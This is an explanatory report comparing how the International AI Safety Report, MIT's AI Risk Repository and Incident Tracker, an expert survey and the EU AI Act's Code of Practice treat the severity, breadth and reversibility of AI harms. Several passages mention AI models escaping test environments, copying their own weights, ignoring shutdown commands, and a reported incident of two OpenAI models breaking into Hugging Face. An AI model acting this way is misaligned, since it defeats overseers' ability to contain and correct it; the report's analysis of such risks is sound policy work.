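The contributors to the Report disagree about how severe the risks may become. To rank risks by severity, they would have had to settle questions such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and they might never have agreed. They can agree much more easily on whether a harm requires a malicious user, as a scam does, or can happen without one, as a hallucination can. Sorting risks this way also lets governments with different values start from the same evidence and set their own priorities, which is reasonable for a document that makes no policy recommendations.

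Sorting risks by mechanism also suggests who could intervene. A developer can vet users or block accounts to hinder malicious use, and can test and retrain a model that malfunctions, but these measures do little about systemic risks such as falling demand for junior writers. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that layered safeguards mainly address malicious use, accidents and malfunctions, and may do less about systemic risks.

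A risk's category indicates almost nothing about how severe it is. Malicious use includes both a cloned voice that tricks someone into sending money and a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Malfunctions range even more widely, from a chatbot that invented a discount for bereaved airline passengers to the extinction of humanity. This matters little if people read the individual sections. It matters more when a ministry or company borrows the three headings for its own risk register and assigns one budget or one official to "malicious use", because nearly all the cases under that heading will be fraud.

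Adding a severity ranking to the International AI Safety Report would bring back the disagreements that its design avoids, but noting whether each harm spreads by itself and whether anyone can undo it might not. These are largely questions about mechanism, which is already the basis for the sorting. Few experts would dispute that a contagious pathogen causes new cases or that a bank can refund a stolen deposit. The report already includes recovery in its definition of loss of control, and it could add a line on spread and recovery to each of the other seven risks without ranking any of them. For labour markets and human autonomy, the accurate entry would often be "unknown".

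## How the MIT AI Risk Repository codes risks and incidents

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks described in published frameworks. The International AI Safety Report discusses eight risks in depth, while the Repository collects as many as its compilers can find and sorts them by cause and by type of harm. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The project's live page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative), still gives 74 frameworks and "over 1700" risks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks.

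The Repository does not grade severity, but two related projects do. The AI Incident Tracker rates the harm in reported incidents, and in a separate survey, 272 experts estimated how much harm each type of risk could cause by 2030.

### From a published framework to a coded entry

Every entry in the repository starts as a category in a document by other authors. Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases in April 2024, screened 7,945 records and read 91 documents in full. They kept 43 that proposed a general classification of AI risks, and later added 31 more that experts and the public had recommended. They left out documents about a single industry or a single type of risk.

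A researcher copies each risk into a spreadsheet with its name, description, page number and source, keeping the original wording. Another step assigns the codes. One person does this for each risk, discussing difficult cases with the team, and codes the risk as its authors presented it without guessing at what they meant. The causal taxonomy has three parts:

| Part | What the coder decides | Share of coded risks |
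|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | When the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers unclear descriptions and mixed cases, such as harm from interactions between people and AI. The coders could apply the causal taxonomy to only 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, mostly because the remaining descriptions were too vague.

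The domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". If a risk fits several subdomains, the coder picks the most relevant one. The coders placed 1,506 risks this way. Nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

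### Why there is no field for severity

The spreadsheet and the two taxonomies have no field for severity, breadth or reversibility. A description may call a risk "catastrophic", but users cannot filter the database by any of these three properties. Slattery and colleagues say they traded some precision for comprehensiveness and "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". They recommend that future research assess severity and likelihood, but do not mention reversibility.

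The Repository does not grade severity because its coders record only what a source says and cannot add a grade that the source lacks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer account, found that only eight of the 65 documents it covers explicitly define risk. Even when a source describes the size of a harm, the Repository has no field for it. For example, one framework added in December 2025 describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including "reach" (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

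The repository can give the same codes to a bounded, reversible harm and to an unbounded one that is irreversible for everyone it kills. Suppose one framework lists the risk that criminals will use AI to write malware that locks a dental practice's files, which the staff can restore from a backup, and another lists the risk that terrorists will use AI to design a contagious pathogen. Both risks would be coded as caused by a human, intentional and occurring after deployment. Both would also belong in the subdomain "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", whose definition includes malware and biological weapons.

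Slattery and colleagues write that AI risks range "from plagiarism to pandemics". A student's AI-assisted plagiarism would get the same three causal codes and the same domain as the pathogen. Only the subdomain would differ, because plagiarism belongs under fraud. The subdomain numbers do not rank the risks either. The 2026 paper numbers weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, while the project's website reverses these numbers, so anyone who combines the two sources should match subdomains by name.

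This is reasonable for a catalogue, because an auditor checking that a company has considered every kind of risk needs a complete list more than a ranked one. But users may treat the number of entries as a measure of importance, especially since Slattery and colleagues suggest using the taxonomies to inform how organisations allocate resources. In the earlier version, toxic content accounted for more entries than cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (8% against 5%), but fewer documents covered it (33% against 57%). Both counts reflect how authors divide up the subject and what they choose to write about.

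### How the Incident Tracker scores harm

The AI Incident Tracker applies the same two taxonomies to events. It covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, reads the reports on each incident and assigns the codes. It also rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm:

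- tangible harms: death or injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment
- less tangible harms: loss of privacy, unequal treatment, exposure to toxic or malicious content, and violations of democratic norms or of people's rights

The scale adds measurable criteria to an AI harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the scale for their expert survey and published that version in full. It may differ from the Tracker's in places, because they raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot. Three of the ten types of harm show how the levels work:

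| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Mostly or partly reversible |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term effects or severe damage to an ecosystem |
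| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Ecosystem collapse or irreversible loss of habitat |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Devastation of a continent or global ecological collapse |

Reversibility is an explicit criterion only for environmental damage. The top level for democratic norms includes "authoritarian lock-in", which implies permanence, but a collapse of democracy that people later reversed could also reach that level. Breadth affects the scores for more types of harm. Privacy scores depend partly on how many people a breach affects, and infrastructure scores rise from local disruption to the collapse of services across continents.

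This can produce odd results for harms that are broad but brief. A worldwide software outage that engineers fix in days could score 5 for infrastructure, because the upper levels don't account for duration, while a single death scores 3. The highest level for physical harm also includes both extinction and a disaster that kills two million people, which humanity would survive, so the score doesn't distinguish Bostrom's "terminal" outcomes from his "endurable" ones.

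Unlike the single risk index in the 2022 draft of HUDERIA, the ten separate scores let a user see whether an incident was serious because of deaths, financial loss or a loss of rights. One of the Tracker's charts shows only each incident's highest score in any category, so mild harms of other types do not lower the score of an incident that caused one grave harm.

### How reliable the scores are

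The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of the LLM's ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the LLM. They then settled their disagreements, and the project compared eight models' classifications with the agreed answers.

The reviewers agreed only modestly about severity. Their agreement was 0.31, usually interpreted as "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A near miss, such as 2 against 3, counts as less disagreement than a wide gap. The low figure may partly reflect the statistic, which can understate agreement when most of the scores are the same. Still, two informed people who read the same reports often disagreed about how bad the harm was.

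Several models matched the agreed severity scores at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. That supports using an LLM when no one has time to read 1,600 incidents, but it is weak evidence that the scores are correct, because the reviewers' own agreement was low and the sample was tiny. The project plans to run a larger study and reclassify every incident with a better model and revised instructions.

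Some of the disagreement probably comes from the reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 paper by editors of that database, concludes that uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable in incident reporting. It therefore proposes ways to make the process more robust to that uncertainty.

The LLM also assigns each incident one of the EU AI Act's risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. An earlier analysis, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, classified 3% of incidents as unacceptable, meaning the Act would prohibit the practice, and 35% as high risk. These levels depend on the type of system and its use, so they do not measure the damage in a particular incident. Assigning them was the hardest task for the models, and four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict.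 After the project clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human standard, but it was tested on the same ten incidents that had guided the changes.

### What the incident scores show

In the earlier analysis, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents in the Tracker, and 329 of those 426 cases involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. For 2025 alone, their share was 57%. About half of all incidents were intentional, and only 2% arose before deployment, compared with 13% of the risks in the Repository.

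Serious incidents appear to be increasing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Severity scores for toxic and malicious content have also risen over the past seven years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident that directly caused more than negligible environmental damage.

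These trends are hard to interpret because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reported incidents might mean that AI is doing more harm, more people are using it, or journalists are more interested in it. The project treats the patterns as indicative and advises users to check them against other evidence.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the Repository's 24 subdomains by likelihood and severity between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and may revise their answers in later rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

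For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely each level was within five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
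|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5%. The risks can overlap, so adding these chances together could count the same harm twice. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

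A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as "catastrophic" here, even if nobody dies and the economy recovers. This helps explain why the estimates are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament estimates at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The choice of experts may also contribute to the gap, because they were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

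The average severity is less informative than the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how to calculate it: multiply each level by its probability and add the results. If the five levels have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the average is

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Averaging the levels treats every step as equal, although the step from level 4 to level 5 involves far more deaths than the step from 1 to 2. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of "negligible" harm or "catastrophic" harm, which might kill over a million people. The problem is milder in the survey results, where false information scores only 0.05 less than dangerous capabilities, although its chance of catastrophe is little more than half as high.

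Saeri and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the scale. A $50 billion loss fits no level, because they raised the catastrophic threshold without moving the upper limit of the level below. They also note that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The experts could not record separately whether a harm was reversible, but some considered it anyway. One wrote that power centralisation creates self-reinforcing dynamics that are hard to reverse by technical means. Another gave discrimination a 30% chance of "severe" harm partly because entire groups could suffer irreversible exclusion from jobs, housing or healthcare. Their severity ratings therefore combine concern about a harm's permanence with concern about its size, and readers can't separate the two.

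### Why past incidents cannot show the worst case

Only one incident in the Tracker caused more than negligible direct environmental damage, yet the experts surveyed gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, even with mitigations. Both findings could be right, because the electricity use of thousands of data centres can do damage that no single incident report describes. The survey figure could also be too high, since it comes from the smallest group of experts.

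The gap for weapons is simpler to explain, because the Tracker records only harms that have already happened. It can therefore contain thousands of scams and no AI-enabled pandemic. This makes it a fair guide to bounded harms such as fraud, but not to unbounded ones.

Scoring the harm that occurred also undervalues near misses. The AI Incident Database includes events in which AI nearly caused harm. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, a scale of actual harm would rate the event "negligible". Yet the developer could learn from the event how its containment fails. A regulator who used severity scores to choose which incidents to investigate would miss it.

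## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Unlike the severity scores in the MIT databases, the categories in the EU's AI Act carry legal duties. The Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment software and systems that decide who gets welfare benefits. Separately, it places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as the Act defines it. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

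The Act's general definition of risk, in Article 3(2), combines the probability of a harm with its severity. None of the 68 definitions in the European Commission's reproduction of Article 3 explains how to measure severity or when a harm counts as reversible.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in four parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

| Part | What it requires | Property of the harm |
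|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities | The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models | None, because this describes the model |
| Significant impact | The risk has a significant impact on the EU market | Scale, but without a figure |
| Reach or negative effects | The impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Breadth or scale |
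| Propagation at scale | The impact can pass along the value chain, from the model to the products and services that companies build on it | Breadth |

The definition sets no minimum loss, whether in deaths, euros or people affected, and does not mention reversibility. Like the codes in the MIT Repository, it can therefore cover both AI-written malware whose damage victims can undo with backups and an AI-designed pathogen.

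In the definition of systemic risk, "propagated at scale" refers to how a model's effects reach the public through the value chain. Read literally, it fits discrimination by a biased model better than the spread of a pathogen. The discrimination spreads because many employers buy software built on the model, and it affects only their applicants. A pathogen passes from person to person without any value chain and has no such limit.

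Recital 110 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) comes closer to the idea of unbounded harm. Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties. This one gives major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health as examples of systemic risk. It also lists harm to democratic processes, the spread of illegal or false content, and models that copy themselves. Another example is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community. In that example the legislators considered how a harm grows, but they did not include the idea in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

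One good reason to leave out a severity floor is that a floor in deaths or euros would exclude a rigged election, which may kill nobody and has no agreed monetary value. But without a floor, it is uncertain what "significant" means. The European Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but its *General FAQ* states that these are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

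### How a model enters the category

The Act classifies models, not individual risks, and it does so mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). A developer can contest this classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

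The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation
- the types of input and output the model handles, such as text or biological sequences
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
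- the number of registered end users

The user numbers give some indication of breadth. The other criteria measure the model's size and abilities, and none measures how much damage a misuse or failure would do. This is defensible for a first filter because a regulator can check computing power before a model causes any harm, whereas estimating severity requires the kind of detailed assessment that the Act demands only from developers of models already in the category.

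"High-impact" is a relative term. A model qualifies by matching the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The European Commission accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation". Adaptation is a good reason to remove a model from the set, because a model that helps people grow a virus can do less damage once hospitals have a vaccine. Falling behind newer models is a much weaker reason, because the old model's instructions work as well as before. The fixed compute threshold limits this problem for now, since a model above it is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities until the Commission raises the threshold.

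### Where the Act does consider reversibility

Reversibility appears in the rules on high-risk uses. The Commission may add a use to the high-risk list if its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* page gives the eleven criteria the Commission must consider in that comparison. They include the intensity of the harm, its ability to affect many people or disproportionately affect one group, and whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". These three criteria are close to the UN test's scale, scope and irremediable character.

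Under the reversibility criterion, the Commission must not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights. Only these harms can put a use on the list, so the Commission can never treat a harm that matters to the decision as easily reversible.

In the HUDERIA benefits example, a team could rate the harm as far more reversible if the agency found the error within a month than if it took a year. Under Article 7, the Commission would have to treat both cases as hard to reverse if the missed payments affected claimants' health or fundamental rights. The criterion could still distinguish a system whose mistakes a caseworker corrects before they affect anyone. The rule probably exists to stop companies from arguing that an appeals process makes a discriminatory system acceptable. It does that well, but it also removes the distinction between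 a short hardship and a permanent loss.

Another criterion is how far existing EU law provides effective redress, excluding claims for damages. This exclusion resembles the UN view that payment alone does not make a harm remediable.

Article 3(49) of the Act uses reversibility in its definition of a serious incident. Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights all qualify. Disruption of critical infrastructure, the harm on this list that engineers can most often repair, qualifies only if it is "serious and irreversible", wording the OECD later followed.

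### What the reporting deadlines imply

The Act and the Code of Practice both set reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, and the Code covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The table combines the deadlines on the European Commission's *Article 73* page with those in the Code.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
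|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

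These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a company must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadlines still imply a ranking by urgency rather than severity. A company has five times as long to report a death as an irreversible infrastructure failure, although death is also irreversible. This may be because authorities can still contain a failing power grid or stop an unlawful practice under way in several countries. Showing that AI contributed to a death may also take longer.

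If that is the reason, the word "irreversible" is badly placed. An early warning is most useful while engineers can still restore the service, and they may not know within two days whether they can. A company that takes the wording literally could delay its report until it finds out.

Breadth affects the deadline only through the category of widespread infringement, which depends on how many countries are affected rather than how many people. Roughly, an unlawful act qualifies if it harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or the company is based. It also qualifies if the same operator commits it in at least three member states at once. A system that harms a few thousand people across several small countries could therefore qualify when one that discriminates against millions in one large country might not.

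The ten-day reporting limit is the same for one death as for ten thousand, unless the event also fits a category with a shorter limit. This matters most for harms that spread. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about tenfold in ten days, so one with a hundred cases on the first day could have a thousand by the deadline.

The Code adds a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) doesn't list. The limit covers both the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Copies of a model can multiply and can't be reliably recalled, so the deadline applies to a possible source of unbounded harm before anyone is hurt. However, the Code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, whereas those in Article 73 start when the company or its customer learns of the incident. An attack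 could therefore continue for weeks before the Code's five days begin.

After the initial report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to address the related systemic risks. A fatal incident can therefore count as resolved even though the harm remains. The developer must describe the harm, the people affected and the chain of events, among other things, but does not have to state whether the harm is reversible.

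### How the Code of Practice works

Independent experts wrote the Code to help developers meet their duties under the Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups behind the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which came out in July 2025. Developers choose whether to sign, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have complied with the Act. A developer that signs agrees to a process with four main steps before it puts a model on the EU market:

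1. **Identify the systemic risks.** The developer lists risks that could stem from the model and decides which of them are systemic. It adds four risks that the Code specifies for every model.
2. **Analyse each one.** The developer tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity.
3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The developer applies criteria that it has set and justified in advance.
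4. **Reduce any unacceptable risk.** The developer adds safeguards and repeats the process before going ahead.

The Code leaves the format of the severity estimate open. It can be a word such as "critical", a matrix of likelihood against impact, or a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. None of these examples separates the size of a harm from its permanence. A matrix that measures impact in euros would give the same impact rating to a €1 billion theft that insurers repay and an oil spill that does €1 billion of lasting damage.

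### Essential and contributing characteristics

Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice lists three essential and six contributing characteristics of systemic risk. The essential characteristics restate the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can propagate at scale across the value chain. Two of the contributing characteristics, dependence on capabilities and dependence on reach, overlap with this definition, and the other four add to it.

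| Contributing characteristic | What it means in the Code | Closest property of a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may emerge at their frontier | None |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Breadth |
| High velocity | The risk can materialise rapidly and may outpace mitigations | Speed of onset |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Boundedness |
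| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes persist and need extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair, or are permanent | Reversibility |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Scale relative to the cause |

This list is better than anything in the Act because it gives reversibility its own entry and defines it by effort, resources and time, so a developer cannot dismiss a harm just because it is repairable in theory. But the entry groups damage that takes decades to repair with permanent damage. It also requires the changes to be "persistent", a property that Klinke and Renn kept separate from reversibility.

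The Code's entry on cascading effects is its closest criterion to whether a harm is unbounded. The two differ because some chain reactions die out by themselves, as an outbreak does when R is below 1. High velocity is a useful criterion to consider alongside cascading effects, because human intervention can't limit a harm that moves faster than people can respond, however good their plan is.

### Does a contributing characteristic change any duty?

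Irreversibility has very little effect on which risks count as systemic under the Code of Practice. It is one of six contributing characteristics, which "inform" the identification of systemic risks. A developer considering a risk outside the four the Code specifies has to analyse its nature, and could decide that a borderline risk is systemic partly because nobody could reverse the harm. The developer must then analyse the risk in full and set criteria for accepting it. But a risk that lacks an essential characteristic is not systemic, however many contributing ones it has, and a risk with none of the six can still be systemic.

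Every developer must treat the four specified risks as systemic, whether or not the particular harm would be permanent.

The Code requires developers to consider the information they gathered during risk identification when they model a risk, estimate it and decide whether it is acceptable. A developer that recorded a harm as irreversible therefore shouldn't ignore that fact later. But the Code doesn't set a stricter standard of acceptance for irreversible harms, or require extra evaluation or a larger safety margin for them. Two developers could record the same irreversible harm and both follow the Code, even if one demanded far stronger safeguards than the other.

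The principle of proportionality might fill some of this gap. Under the Code's recitals, a developer's scrutiny should be proportionate to the systemic risk, and a reasonable developer would count permanence as part of that risk. But a regulator would find it hard to enforce this principle, because the developer could reply that it had estimated severity as required and that the estimate already included permanence.

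Adding one sentence to the Code could fix this by requiring a wider safety margin for any risk that a developer has marked as difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code already requires a margin to cover uncertainty about the model's capabilities, the quality of the tests and the strength of the safeguards. Irreversibility is a good reason to widen it, because a developer that underestimates such a risk may be unable to undo the harm, whereas it can correct a mistake about a reversible risk after the first incident.

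### The four specified risks

The specified risks resemble the more severe entries in the *International AI Safety Report*, and two of them include a condition about size or breadth.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Condition on size or breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to obtain or more damaging | None |
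| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |
| Cyber offence | Enabling sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Attacks must be large-scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs | Targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

None of the four descriptions mentions recovery, and the omission is most noticeable for loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the term applies only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under the Code of Practice, it covers any loss of reliable control over a model, so an agent that ignores a shutdown command for ten minutes falls under the same specified risk as one that nobody can ever stop. The broader wording suits a document about prevention, because developers should study the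 ten-minute failure before a longer one happens. But readers can't tell much from the label about how bad the outcome would be.

The chemical and biological entry groups a contagious pathogen with a nerve agent, as the International AI Safety Report does. A developer could separate them in its own scenarios, and the Code lets it decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

Discrimination, privacy violations, environmental damage and the concentration of power appear in a longer list of examples, not among the four. Developers must draw on these examples when they compile their own list of possible risks.

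### Risk tiers and acceptance

Developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the Code of Practice limits how they may do it. For each specified risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Adding estimates of the risk is optional, so a tier can be defined by capability alone, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, with no estimate of how many people might die. For other systemic risks, the developer may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

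The developer must explain how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, at an acceptable level. It must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier its existing models have reached. OpenAI, for example, has written a separate document on how it complies with the Code.

If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", then add safeguards and reassess. Developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and the Code addresses this only indirectly. Its examples of safeguards include not offering the weights for download initially, and its security requirements for a model end once the weights are public. A separate rule for open-weight releases would have been clearer, since developers cannot enforce decisions about these models after release.

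The Code handles near misses better than the AI Incident Tracker does. After a near miss, a developer may have to update its risk report on the model and reconsider whether its reasons for accepting the risk still hold, even if no harm occurred.

### The legislators' objection and the final text

An earlier draft of the Code provoked a dispute about severity. In March 2025, eight of the Act's negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. One of them was Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the law. They objected that the draft made it voluntary for developers to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said lawmakers had never intended.

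Their legal argument was that the draft confused which models belong in the systemic-risk category with which risks the developers of those models must assess. They argued that a model's capability and reach determine whether it belongs in the category, and that once it does, its developer must assess all its risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They considered these risks significant by nature, so they said the Code should not narrow them further by severity. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms must assess a broad set of risks after the Commission has designated them.

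The letter is convincing about fundamental rights, since Article 3(65) lists them alongside public health and security and nothing there suggests they matter less. Its argument about severity is less convincing, because the definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and to have a significant impact. Those requirements would be redundant if every risk from a designated model qualified automatically. For example, a model that sometimes gets a historical date wrong affects many people slightly, but few people would call that a systemic risk.

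The final Code of Practice shows why the drafters kept a shorter mandatory list. Its recitals tie the required effort to the size of the risk, in line with Article 56 of the Act. Unclear parts of the appendix on risks are to be interpreted in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk. The drafters also based the four specified risks on "international approaches", which the Act required them to take into account. Governments and companies outside the EU already focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a similar list made it easier for one company to satisfy several authorities.

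The drafters gave the legislators part of what they wanted. Developers must now cover all five types of risk in Article 3(65) when they identify systemic risks, and the examples they must consider include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. A developer may still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk and take it no further. But its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must describe how it identified the risks, so officials can at least question the conclusion.

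Severity, which the legislators saw as a way to limit the list, therefore became a guide for interpreting doubtful cases and something to estimate for every identified risk. The legislators did not raise reversibility in their objection. It ended up among the contributing characteristics, where it has much less influence, though it might have helped settle the argument. Some violations of fundamental rights are hard to undo, such as a wrongful deportation to a country that then imprisons the person. A test based on permanence would have given these violations priority without requiring many deaths or a large financial loss.

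### What is in force in late 2026

The rules that classify models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page. Developers then had a year before the Commission could enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

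An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier, on 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page gives its full text. The law does not change the definitions of risk, systemic risk and serious incident, the compute threshold, the Annex XIII criteria or the reporting deadlines. It postpones most rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reversibility criterion in Article 7 is among the postponed rules. The deadlines in Article 73 will also have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because they bind only providers of high-risk systems. For now, the most important incident deadlines are those in the voluntary Code, backed by the Act's general duty on developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without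 undue delay.

The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies this complete ban partly by the potentially "serious lasting psychological" harm to victims and by the technology's ability to enable abuse at scale, although neither the permanence nor the breadth of harm is a formal test for prohibiting a practice.

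Incident reporting faced its first test in July 2026, just before enforcement began, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Code counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, so it would now call for a developer to report an event like this within five days of learning that its model was involved.

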